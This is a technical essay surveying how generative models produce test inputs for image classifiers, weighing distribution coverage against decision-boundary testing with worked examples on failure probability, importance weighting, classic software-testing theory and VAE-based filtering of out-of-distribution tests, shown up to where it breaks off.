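# Testing deep learning with generative models: covering the data distribution or probing the decision boundary

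## How generative models produce test inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures kept out of training. Since about 2017, software testing researchers have supplemented these real pictures with artificial ones. In one approach, the tester trains a second network, a generative model, on the same kind of data, uses it to make new pictures, and looks for ones that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is called the system under test, and a program that produces new inputs to expose wrong behaviour is called a test input generator. Much of the research uses small, clean datasets, especially MNIST, which holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels.

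### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Accuracy on a test set estimates how often a classifier will be right across all the inputs it might encounter, which no developer can collect in full. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that developers instead average over a finite sample and hope that it is large enough and comes from the right distribution. Large samples are expensive to label. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) count this cost among the main obstacles to testing deep learning systems.

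A random sample also contains few unusual cases. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a trailer that was white against a bright sky, and notes that the company's test set included no such scene. The paper also imagines a network that distinguishes faces from cars but mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary testing would rarely reveal this mistake, because few photographs show clowns. A clown's face is a rare input, meaning that it is improbable under the data distribution but still clearly part of the task.

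Random pixels make poor test inputs because nearly all of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size look like static, and a neural network will still return an output for them. A conventional square-root function can reject a negative number with an error message, but a neural network accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures, which will return the name of an animal when it receives a picture of a car. The hard part is finding meaningful inputs that produce wrong outputs. A generative model helps because its training data make it more likely to produce recognisable pictures.

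### Three kinds of generative model

A generative model turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. The set of all such vectors is the latent space. A tester changes the vector, generates a new picture and runs the classifier on it.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each latent coordinate. Training then draws a vector $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from $z$. The training objective,

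$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

rewards accurate rebuilding and subtracts a penalty when the encoder's distribution $q$ strays from a standard bell curve $p(z)$. The noise matters for testing. Since the decoder has to rebuild the same picture from slightly different vectors, neighbouring vectors come to produce similar pictures. With only two latent coordinates one can print the whole space as a sheet, and Kingma and Welling did so for MNIST: across the sheet, one digit shades into the next. A tester can encode a real 5, nudge one coordinate and decode a slightly different 5, or something that is no longer a 5.

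*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into pictures, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture is real. In theory, training ends with the generator reproducing the data distribution exactly and the discriminator assigning a probability of one half to every picture. In practice, the generator can collapse, so that many different vectors yield the same picture, and a tester who relied on it would miss whole kinds of input without noticing. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two latent vectors, a 1 gradually changed into a 5. A plain GAN has no encoder, so the tester starts from a random vector rather than a real picture. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so the tester can request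 a particular digit, such as a 5.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, training mixes a real picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the step number $t$ grows, until only noise remains. The network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, often a thousand in the early versions. The latent vector here is the starting noise, and it is as large as the picture itself, so the usual description of a latent space as small and compressed does not fit.

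Early diffusion models also injected fresh noise at every step. In an experiment from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), a single noisy latent gave several different faces. A tester who changes such a latent cannot tell which differences in the picture come from the change and which come from chance. Song and colleagues removed the fresh noise, so that each starting point gives one picture and the points on a path between two starting points give sensible intermediate pictures. A tester can also run this deterministic version backwards to recover the noise behind a real photograph, as in the experiments in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021).

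Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion add a written prompt and run the diffusion on a compressed code, which a decoder expands into a picture. Not every point in that compressed space is usable. *Interpolating between Images with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that blending two finished codes directly "completely fails to generate reasonable images", so its method adds noise to the codes before blending them and then removes it. The term "latent space" therefore covers rather different objects, and a small step in one may not correspond to a small step in another.

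Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, nonetheless used the same basic move for all three kinds of model:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{old}} + \delta\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\delta$ sets the size of the step. The program doubles $\delta$ when the search stalls. To avoid unrealistic images, it clips each coordinate to the range seen during the generative model's training.

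### Changing pixels, or changing a drawing

The earliest of these tools had no generative model. DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) starts with a picture that several networks classify alike. It computes how each pixel affects the networks' scores, then alters the pixels so that one network's score for the original class falls while the others' scores stay high. It also favours changes that activate internal units no earlier test had activated. To keep the pictures plausible, it allows only certain alterations, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same scene.

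A year later, *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needed only one network and made changes too faint to see, on average about 90% smaller than DeepXplore's. Such faint changes keep a school bus recognizable, but they also keep every test close to its seed, the picture it started from, so there are large regions of ordinary input that the tool cannot produce. Riccio and Tonella add that this pixel noise resembles an attacker's work more than anything a camera is likely to produce, and they consider these tools better suited to security testing.

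A tester can also build a model of the input by hand. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) does this with a tool named DeepJanus. The tool converts a handwritten digit into a drawing made of Bézier curves, moves the curves' control points, and turns the drawing back into pixels. The strokes stay smooth, so small edits still look like handwriting. For a simulated self-driving car, DeepJanus moves the control points of a road's centre line, under constraints such as not letting the road cross itself. It looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. For example, a misclassified 5 should be one that people can barely read or would take for a 6 if the classifier is good, but it is often an obvious 5 if the classifier is poor.

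The drawback is that someone has to devise the representation. Curves suit digits, but when the same two researchers compared generators in 2022, they found no workable equivalent for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They ran DeepJanus only on digits. Much of the appeal of a generative model is that it learns its representation from data, but the tester gives up explicit rules about what may change.

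### The decision boundary

A classifier gives every class a score, typically between 0 and 1 with a total of 1, and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose that a network separates cats from dogs, and a tester gradually changes the latent vector behind a picture of a cat:

| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Cat minus dog | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | cat |
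| Small change | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | cat |
| Larger change | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | cat |
| Slightly larger again | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.02 | dog |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. In this example the tester crosses it somewhere between the last two rows. With more than two classes, Maryam and colleagues take the score of the expected class and subtract the highest score among the other classes. This gap shrinks towards zero as the picture nears the boundary and turns negative once the classifier gives an unexpected answer. A search program can keep the vectors with the smallest gap and vary them again. It needs the classifier's scores but no access to the network's internals.

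The decision boundary is a property of the trained network, so a score of 0.52 may not mean that the picture itself is ambiguous. In a bad network, the boundary can run through pictures that people would easily recognise as cats. A network can also give a dog score of 0.99 to a grey smear.

### When a wrong answer counts

An unexpected output is evidence against a classifier only if the test input is valid and its expected label is still correct. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited dog may look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal. Label preservation is a separate condition, which requires that people would still put the changed picture in the same class as its seed. Maryam and colleagues show the difference with misclassified digits. If a digit is supposed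 to be a 9 and people still read it as a 9, it is valid and label-preserving, so the classifier is wrong. If it has clearly become another digit, it is valid but the expected label is no longer correct, and the classifier may well be right. If nobody can read it, it is invalid and no label would be correct.

Byun and colleagues distinguish a failure, the wrong output a tester observes, from a fault, its underlying cause in the training data, the model's definition or the learning software. Confusing a mule with a donkey probably has a different cause from confusing a donkey with a cat after someone has altered the pixels. One fault can also produce many failures. Pei and colleagues concede that tiny edits to one image that causes a failure yield many more with the same root cause, so a tool that reports a thousand failures may have found anywhere from one to a thousand faults.

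### Four ways to decide that an output is wrong

Nobody has labeled a newly generated image with the right answer, so testers need a rule, called a test oracle, to decide whether the tested model's output is wrong. The studies use four such rules.

The most common way to decide whether a generated input exposes a failure is to compare the classifier's answer with the seed's known label. The tester starts from a picture of a 5, changes it modestly and counts any answer other than 5 as a failure. If the change has turned the 5 into a 6, the tester wrongly counts the correct answer as a failure. Faint pixel noise rarely changes what a picture shows. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 pictures that DLFuzz had made and found none that had changed identity. A small step in latent space is more likely to cause this problem because it can alter the digit's shape. The label is also less reliable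 for GANs and diffusion models than for VAEs that start from labelled pictures. Maryam and colleagues start their VAE from real test pictures with existing labels, but for GANs and diffusion models the label is the class they requested, and the model may have drawn something else.

DeepXplore finds likely errors without labeled data by looking for inputs on which models disagree. If one network returns "car" and another returns "face", at least one is probably wrong. The disagreement does not show which one, and an invalid image has no correct label. The method also misses every mistake that the networks share. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because developers build networks independently. That seems optimistic, since the networks they compared on each task used the same dataset and could have been affected by the same gaps in it. The search can also fail when networks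 are too similar. When the training sets of two networks differed by one image out of 60,000, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

DLFuzz has the same network classify a picture before and after an invisible edit, and records the edited picture as a failure if the prediction changes. As long as the edit does not change what the picture shows, two different predictions cannot both be right. DLFuzz does not determine which one is wrong, so it records a failure even when the network misclassified the original and classified the edited picture correctly. It also misses errors when the network makes the same wrong prediction both times.

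Human judgement is the only one of the four that checks validity directly. It is slow and costs money, and people disagree about blurred or tiny pictures. Riccio and Tonella showed each picture to two people and discarded the ones they disagreed about, which probably removed some of the most borderline cases.

### What to aim for

A tester who has a generator and an oracle must still choose which pictures to generate. A talk at FSE 2025, a software engineering conference, called for generative models that produce realistic, diverse output and that testers can steer towards particular regions of the input space.

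One option is distribution coverage, in which the tester generates inputs that represent the data the system was trained on or will meet in use. The tester can sample each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs, or sample all kinds equally so that rare ones aren't neglected. The other option is boundary testing, in which the tester searches for inputs, common or rare, at which the system is close to changing its answer.

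## What each aim can and cannot tell a tester

Before deploying a classifier, developers may want to know how often it will be wrong. They may also want examples of its errors so they can improve it. A set of tests that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other, and most of the disagreement over what to aim for comes from confusing the two.

### The failure probability in use

Write $Q(x)$ for the probability that the next input the system meets in use is $x$. Over all possible inputs these probabilities add up to one, and together they form the operational profile. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 if the system gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets $x$ right. The failure probability in use is

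$$\theta = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x),$$

which is the combined probability of every input that the system gets wrong. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define it this way for ordinary software, and the definition fits a neural network equally well. Small values add up quickly. With $\theta$ at 1.77%, the chance of getting 100 inputs in a row right is $(1-\theta)^{100}$, or about 17%.

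Testers cannot compute the sum directly because they know $f(x)$ for only a tiny fraction of the inputs. But if they draw inputs independently with the probabilities $Q$, the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$.

Suppose instead that the tester draws inputs with some other probabilities $V(x)$, for example by favouring pictures near the decision boundary. The expected share of failures becomes $\sum_x V(x) f(x)$, which Frankl and colleagues call the detection rate. It bears "no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use. The tester can correct for this with importance weights, counting each failure as $Q(x)/V(x)$ failures:

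$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{Q(x_i)}{V(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } V.$$

An input that the tester picks ten times as often as it occurs in use then gets a weight of one tenth. On average, the $V$ in the denominator cancels the $V$ in the sampling, which leaves $\sum_x Q(x) f(x)$ again. This only works if $V(x)$ is above zero wherever the system can fail in use, because weighting can't account for failures that the generator never produces. The tester also has to know both probabilities, at least for each region of inputs, and $V$ is usually unknown when a search program varies latent vectors until two scores are equal.

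### Three regions and a thousand tests

Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three regions. Typical inputs make up 94% of use, and the classifier gets 0.5% of them wrong. Inputs near its decision boundary make up 5%, and it gets 20% of them wrong. The last 1% are rare inputs on which the classifier gives high scores but is wrong 30% of the time. The table gives the expected number of failures for testers who each run 1,000 tests.

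| Region | Contribution to $\theta$ | Proportional tests | Boundary tests only | Tests spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.94 × 0.5% = 0.47% | 4.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Near the boundary | 0.05 × 20% = 1.00% | 10 | 200 | 66.7 |
| Rare, confidently wrong | 0.01 × 30% = 0.30% | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1.77% | 17.7 | 200 | 168.3 |

The proportional tester sees about 18 failures and gets an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The boundary tester sees 200 failures, all from the boundary region, which is a rate eleven times too high. Importance weighting corrects only part of this error. Each boundary failure gets a weight of 0.05, so the 200 failures count as 10 and the estimate comes to 1.0%. This is the boundary region's contribution to $\theta$, and so a lower bound on it. Adding more boundary tests cannot recover the missing 0.77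 percentage points, which come from the other two regions.

Spreading the tests evenly also gives a misleading raw failure rate, 16.8%, but weighting can correct this one completely. The weights are 2.82 for typical inputs, 0.15 for boundary inputs and 0.03 for rare ones, and the weighted total is 17.7 failures per thousand, again with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The even spread also puts 333 tests in the rare region, compared with 10 under proportional testing, which reduces the standard error of that region's failure rate from 14 points to about 2.5.

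An even spread is not always better. If the tester had divided the rare inputs into 99 regions, only 10 tests would have gone to the typical region, and the standard error would have exceeded 2 points, which is more than the quantity the tester wants to estimate.

The boundary tester's findings are also valuable in this example, because boundary inputs cause more than half of all failures in use, and eliminating those failures would lower $\theta$ to 0.77%. But the tester can't learn this from the 200 failures alone. If boundary inputs made up 0.05% of use instead of 5%, the same search would find the same 200 failures, but eliminating all boundary failures would lower $\theta$ by only 0.01 percentage points.

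### What proportional sampling costs

Proportional tests give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, but they find rare failures slowly. If a failure region, meaning a set of inputs that the system always gets wrong, has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ proportional tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore takes about $3/p$ tests. If $p$ is 0.00001, the tester needs about 300,000 tests, more than four times the number of images in MNIST, and a person or a program has to judge every output. If the system errs on only 30% of the inputs in the region, the number rises to about a million.

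A boundary search might reach the same region in a few dozen steps if it starts in the right place and the region touches the decision boundary. Frankl and colleagues accept that when failures are very improbable in use, deliberately looking for them is the only option with some hope of improving the program further. They add that even a successful search cannot demonstrate how reliable the program has become. For that, the tester still needs the $3/p$ rule, which also works in reverse. About 300,000 proportional tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that $\theta$ is below 0.00001.

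### The classifier's boundary and the true boundary

Besides the classifier's own decision boundary there is a true boundary, where the correct answer changes, and failures lie between the two.

A path through latent space might run from a clear cat at position 0 to a clear dog at position 1. If people stop seeing a cat at 0.6 but the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5, every picture between 0.5 and 0.6 is a failure, because the classifier labels it "dog" and people call it a cat. A boundary search settles around 0.5, and a picture at 0.51 is good evidence against the classifier.

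If the developers then improve the classifier until it switches at 0.6, exactly where people do, the search will follow the boundary there and return pictures of something between a cat and a dog. An oracle that relies on the seed's label will still report failures just past 0.6, even though the classifier makes no real mistakes on this path.

A good classifier often misclassifies even natural pictures near its decision boundary. If a network's scores match its accuracy, it will be wrong on about 48% of the pictures to which it gives a top score of 0.52. So a high failure rate near the boundary is, by itself, little evidence that the boundary is in the wrong place.

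A search for the decision boundary can miss confident errors. For example, suppose a network that sorts road scenes into "clear" and "blocked" was trained without images of a white trailer against a bright sky. As such a trailer moves into view, the correct answer changes to "blocked", but the network's score for "clear" may stay at 0.99. The true boundary runs through this part of the input space, while the classifier's boundary is far from it. A search guided by the gap between the two scores has nothing to follow here, because no small change to the image narrows the gap.

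*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing near the boundary anyway, because inputs there often expose how a system handles edge cases and transitions between kinds of input. If a network gives high probabilities to both 5 and 6 for the same digit, it makes sense to explore between those two classes before trying unrelated ones. DeepGini, a tool that decides which unlabelled pictures people should label first, relies on a similar assumption. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022), it treats a picture as a likely mistake if the network gives similar probabilities to every class. That is a sensible way to spend a small labelling budget, but it would give the lowest priority to confident mistakes such as the white trailer.

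### The same dispute in ordinary software testing

Testers of ordinary programs argued about this long before anyone tested neural networks. Boundary value testing, a standard method, picks inputs at the edges of what a program accepts. For a function that adds two integers, Weissl and colleagues list five values for each integer: the smallest allowed, the next one up, an ordinary value, the one just below the largest, and the largest. Testing every combination takes 25 tests.

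*A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) turned the idea into a method with a guarantee. A program's conditions divide its inputs into domains, each with its own path through the code. If a programmer writes "more than 6" where the specification has "more than 5", the border between two domains is in the wrong place. In a later account, reprinted in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983), the program's own border is the "given border" and the right one is the "correct border". These correspond to a classifier's boundary and the true one.

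With two numerical inputs, the border is a line. The tester places two points on it and a third between them, a small distance $\varepsilon$ to one side. If the correct border lies further out on that side, the third point gives a wrong output. If it lies on the other side, the two points on the line give wrong outputs. If it crosses the line at an angle, at least one of the three points does. The method catches every misplaced border unless the error is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and for $N$ inputs it needs at most $N+3$ tests per border. One reason to make this effort is that partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests each class, is relatively poor at catching small shifts of a border, as Zhao, Lyu and Min report in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications*.

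The guarantee holds only if the borders are straight and an oracle can determine with certainty whether each output is correct. A point on the wrong side of a border must also produce a wrong output, since the tester would otherwise see no error. Finally, no border can be missing, as one is in the white trailer example. If the programmer forgot a condition, there is no given border to place tests around, and White and his co-authors concede that a method based on the program's own paths cannot systematically discover the omission.

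Partition testing also had critics. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a 1984 simulation in which Duran and Ntafos compared it with random testing. They divided the inputs into 25 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of consisting almost entirely of failures, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing took one input from each class, while random testing took 25 inputs regardless of class. The two methods performed almost equally well, and 32 random tests were enough to match the 25 partition tests. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation, partition testing found at least one failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. In all the settings they tried, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

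The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor changed the model so that random inputs seldom hit the classes with the most failures. In one setting, partition testing then found a failure 71% of the time, against 48% for random testing. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it directs more tests to inputs that are likely to fail. Dividing them neatly and testing one from each class for the sake of coverage gains little. They also argued that tests meant to find failures should be unusual, whereas only tests that resemble daily use can give confidence in daily performance, a distinction that earlier comparisons had blurred.

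Their measure, the chance of seeing at least one failure, is still higher for testers who search where failures are dense. In the three-region example, 20 boundary tests would find at least one failure with probability 99%, compared with 30% for 20 proportional tests. A developer cannot tell from either figure how good the system will be after the repairs.

Musa (1993) argued in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that if a company has to ship on a fixed date and testing stops early, a tester who has followed the operational profile will at least have tested the most-used operations most. Musa claimed that this gives the highest reliability practically achievable in the time.

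Frankl and colleagues tested that kind of claim with algebra. They compared "operational testing", which draws inputs from the profile, with "debug testing", which looks for failures and in which they include boundary methods. Suppose that a program has several failure regions, that region $i$ has probability $q_i$ in use and that a single test hits it with probability $d_i$. Suppose too that programmers remove a whole region as soon as one test lands in it. After $T$ tests the expected failure probability is

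$$E(\theta) = \sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^T.$$

In operational testing, $d_i = q_i$. Debug testing does better if it hits every region more often than operational use does, but this condition is hard to meet.

For the three-region classifier, with one failure region inside each of its regions, this formula shows that which method is better can depend on the number of tests. After 20 tests, boundary testing lowers the failure probability from 1.77% to about 0.78%, while proportional testing lowers it only to 1.53%. After about 120 tests, they are level. After 1,000, proportional testing is at 0.02%, while boundary testing is still at 0.77% because it never tests the other regions. In an example from Frankl and colleagues with different numbers, the crossover comes at about 1,318 tests. So Musa's claim doesn't hold in general, but it holds better the longer testing goes on.

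Their most striking case has one large failure region of probability 0.01 and five small ones of 0.001 each. Each tester has six tests, and the target is a failure probability of 0.01 after repairs. The debug tester has good hunches about the small regions, so one test aimed at each has an even chance of hitting it. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, and the operational tester only 9% of the time. Yet the debug tester reaches the target in 4.1% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester. Reaching it requires repairing either the large region or all five small ones, and the debug tester aims only one test at the large region. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging continues with apparent success while the program gets no better for its users.

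### What carries over to neural networks

The arithmetic of $\theta$ applies unchanged, as does the warning against ranking testing methods by counting failures. The formula for $E(\theta)$ is less well supported here because it depends on how programmers repair software.

Frankl and colleagues assume that every repair removes failures and adds none. A programmer can correct one condition and leave the rest of the program alone, but developers of a neural network usually add training pictures and retrain, which can change the output on any input, including those the old network got right. The 0.02% in the example is therefore optimistic for a classifier, and a cautious developer would re-estimate $\theta$ after each round of training. Frankl and colleagues also avoid the word "fault" where they can, because people tend to identify a fault by whatever change happened to remove the failures,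 and another team might have made a different change. This caution matters more for a neural network because its faults can lie in its training data.

The assumption of a perfect oracle is also hard to defend, especially near the decision boundary, where boundary testers work. An image on the border between 5 and 6 may have no correct label, whereas a sum has a correct answer even when its inputs are exactly on a border.

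Domain testing also loses its efficiency. Under White and Cohen's formula, testing one straight border for 28-by-28 images, which have 784 pixels, would take up to 787 tests. A network's boundary is not a single flat surface, and White and Cohen warn that curved borders can require an inordinate number of tests. One of their assumptions does hold automatically for classifiers, though. An input on the wrong side of the boundary always gets a different answer, because the output is the name of the region containing the input.

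Partition testing works best when the inputs in each class all succeed or all fail together. Neural networks fall well short of this, since DLFuzz could change a network's answer with an edit that nobody could see. Testing one picture from each class therefore reveals little about the rest of the class. Marijan and Gotlieb stress that machine learning systems can also give different outputs for the same input. A finished image classifier usually doesn't, but for a system that does, $f(x)$ becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The sum still works, but the tester has to run each input more than once.

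### Objections to each aim

The strongest objection to distribution coverage is that the tester rarely knows $Q$. Frankl and colleagues admit that even a rough profile takes developers considerable effort. Many testers of neural networks substitute the training data's distribution, and Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, show how misleading that can be. They trained a network on upright MNIST digits and then rotated the test images. Accuracy was 99% on upright digits, 75% at 30 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. A tester who drew only upright digits would estimate $\theta$ at 1%. If one digit in ten were tilted by 30 degrees in use and the rest were upright, the true value would be about 3.4%.

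This is a good reason to distrust a single estimate, but it doesn't favour boundary testing, which uses no profile and so gives no estimate. A tester can do better by estimating the failure rate separately for each kind of input, upright and tilted, and recomputing the total for several plausible profiles. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) requires any description of the population to include the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common. Once the rare kinds are listed, the tester can sample them as heavily as needed and then weight the results to match each profile.

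The formula for $\theta$ counts a misread digit and a fatal crash as one failure each, and Frankl and colleagues say that they leave consequences out. Hamlet and Taylor thought that testers should search deliberately for catastrophic failures, because users may otherwise discover them too late. To account for harm, the tester can multiply each term by the severity $c(x)$ of the failure, which gives the expected loss $\sum_x Q(x) f(x) c(x)$. A failure with a probability of one in a million can then contribute more to the sum than all the others combined, and it would be reckless to wait for it to turn up in proportional tests.

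Boundary testing searches for hard inputs and will find them for any classifier that has to separate two classes, because inputs near the boundary are hard. To tell whether the network is wrong, people have to check the pictures. If they confidently see a 5 and the network answers 6, the network's boundary is in the wrong place, and the tester needs no operational profile to establish that. One such picture refutes a claim that the network reads every clear 5 correctly. If people can't agree on what the picture shows, the tester has learned where the boundary is but not whether it is wrong.

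A boundary search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. The classifier may be good, or the search may only have started from the wrong seeds. Hamlet and Taylor similarly argued that when developers repair a program in response to failed tests, its passing those tests afterwards is no reason for confidence. The tester can't rely on the method's average record either. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) extended the comparison by letting the quality of the programs vary. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results from the same two researchers, in which a debug tester who beats operational testing on average still has more variable results, and so a greater chance of delivering a program that fails unacceptably often. A developer with many low-stakes classifiers could reasonably accept that risk, but someone who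 has to approve a single safety-critical one probably shouldn't, at least without a final round of proportional tests.

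## Rejecting tests that do not resemble the training data

An input that a system will never receive in use has $Q(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to $\theta$, however badly the classifier handles it. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels until an answer changes without accounting for this, and some of the resulting pictures may be unlike anything in the training data. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) proposed training a generative model to recognise and reject such pictures.

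The argument for rejecting these tests starts from ordinary programs, which usually check an input before using it. A booking system that receives an impossible date returns an error, and testers can examine that check separately from the rest of the code. A neural network has no separate check and runs much the same calculation on random noise as on a digit, so testers learn little from noise about how the network reads digits. Developers also have to look through the failures, and they may give up on the tool if they keep finding meaningless inputs.

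Dola and colleagues call an input valid if it follows the distribution of the training data. That is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's definition, which only requires that a person can confidently label the input. The more neutral terms are in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or OOD.

### How the validator scores a picture

The validator is a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier. Its decoder is probabilistic: for each pixel $i$ it returns a predicted value $\hat\mu_i$ and a spread $\hat\sigma_i$. To check a picture $x$, the program encodes it, draws one latent vector and decodes that vector into predictions for every pixel. It then computes how well the original picture fits those predictions. If each prediction is a bell curve, the logarithm of the score is

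$$\log p(x \mid \hat\mu, \hat\sigma) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \log\hat\sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi\right].$$

Suppose the decoder predicts 0.5 for a pixel, with a spread of 0.1. If the pixel's actual value is 0.6, the first term is 0.5, and if it is 0.8, the first term is 4.5. Predicting a wider spread would reduce the first term, but the $\log\hat\sigma_i$ term penalises that. A VAE that has only seen digits should reconstruct a digit well and a shoe badly, so the shoe should get a low score. Dola and colleagues call the score the "reconstruction probability", although strictly it is a density.

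The tester still has to choose the score below which the validator rejects a picture. For each training dataset, Dola and colleagues chose a second dataset to stand for anomalies, with pictures of the same size but no categories in common. For MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of rejected pictures that are anomalies and recall $R$ is the share of anomalies that are rejected.

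On MNIST, the best F-measure was 0.99. The validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digit images and accepted 1.42% of the clothing images. On SVHN, the F-measure was 0.94, and the validator wrongly rejected 2.4% of the valid images and accepted 6.19% of the invalid ones.

### What it rejected

Dola and colleagues ran the validator on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that analyses a network's calculations to find inputs that activate more neurons. They used four classifiers for each dataset. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the tests.

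Rejection rates varied widely around this average. The validator rejected every test DeepConcolic produced on both datasets. For DeepXplore on MNIST, the rate depended on the type of alteration. The validator rejected more than 90% of the tests made by covering part of the digit but fewer than 1% of those made with the "blackout" setting, perhaps because small black patches barely show on MNIST's black background. It rejected 94% and 63% of the tests made by changing brightness on two of the networks, and under 1% on the other two. For DLFuzz, it rejected between 36% and 46% of the tests on three MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.

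The DLFuzz figures should make testers cautious. The tool's developers found no images whose identity had changed, so faint noise can apparently move a digit outside the training distribution, as measured by a VAE, while leaving it readable.

### Inflated neuron coverage

All three tools are designed to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold on at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure how much of the code their tests run.

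Dola and colleagues compared 100 accepted and 100 rejected DeepXplore tests on a small MNIST network with 52 neurons. The accepted tests activated 36 neurons and the rejected ones 35, so coverage could not be used to tell the two groups apart. Together they activated 42, which means that adding the rejected tests, which do not resemble the training data, raised coverage from 69% to 81%. Another 100 accepted tests might have added a few neurons too, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the increase is spurious.

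A finer measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into bins and counts the bins that the tests reach. On the same network, DeepXplore's accepted tests reached 11.3% of the bins and its rejected tests reached 58%. Part of that gap may be due to the larger number of rejected tests, since most of the brightness and covering tests were rejected. Across all networks, tools and coverage measures, rejected tests achieved at least as much coverage as accepted ones 72% of the time. However, rejected tests inflated coverage mostly on MNIST. On three of the four SVHN networks, the neuron coverage of accepted and rejected tests differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

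There are also reasons to doubt that increasing neuron coverage is useful. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) argues that a neuron isn't comparable to a line of code, because neurons in a layer work together and even an "unactivated" one can affect the answer. It proposes measuring how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. If this argument is right, neuron coverage is still not a good target after OOD tests are removed, even though the measurement is cleaner.

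### Building the validator into the search

Filtering finished tests wastes the effort that went into the rejected ones. Dola and colleagues therefore added the validator's score to DeepXplore's own objective $J(x)$, which rewards disagreement between networks and new neuron activations:

$$J(x) + \lambda\,p(x \mid \hat\mu, \hat\sigma).$$

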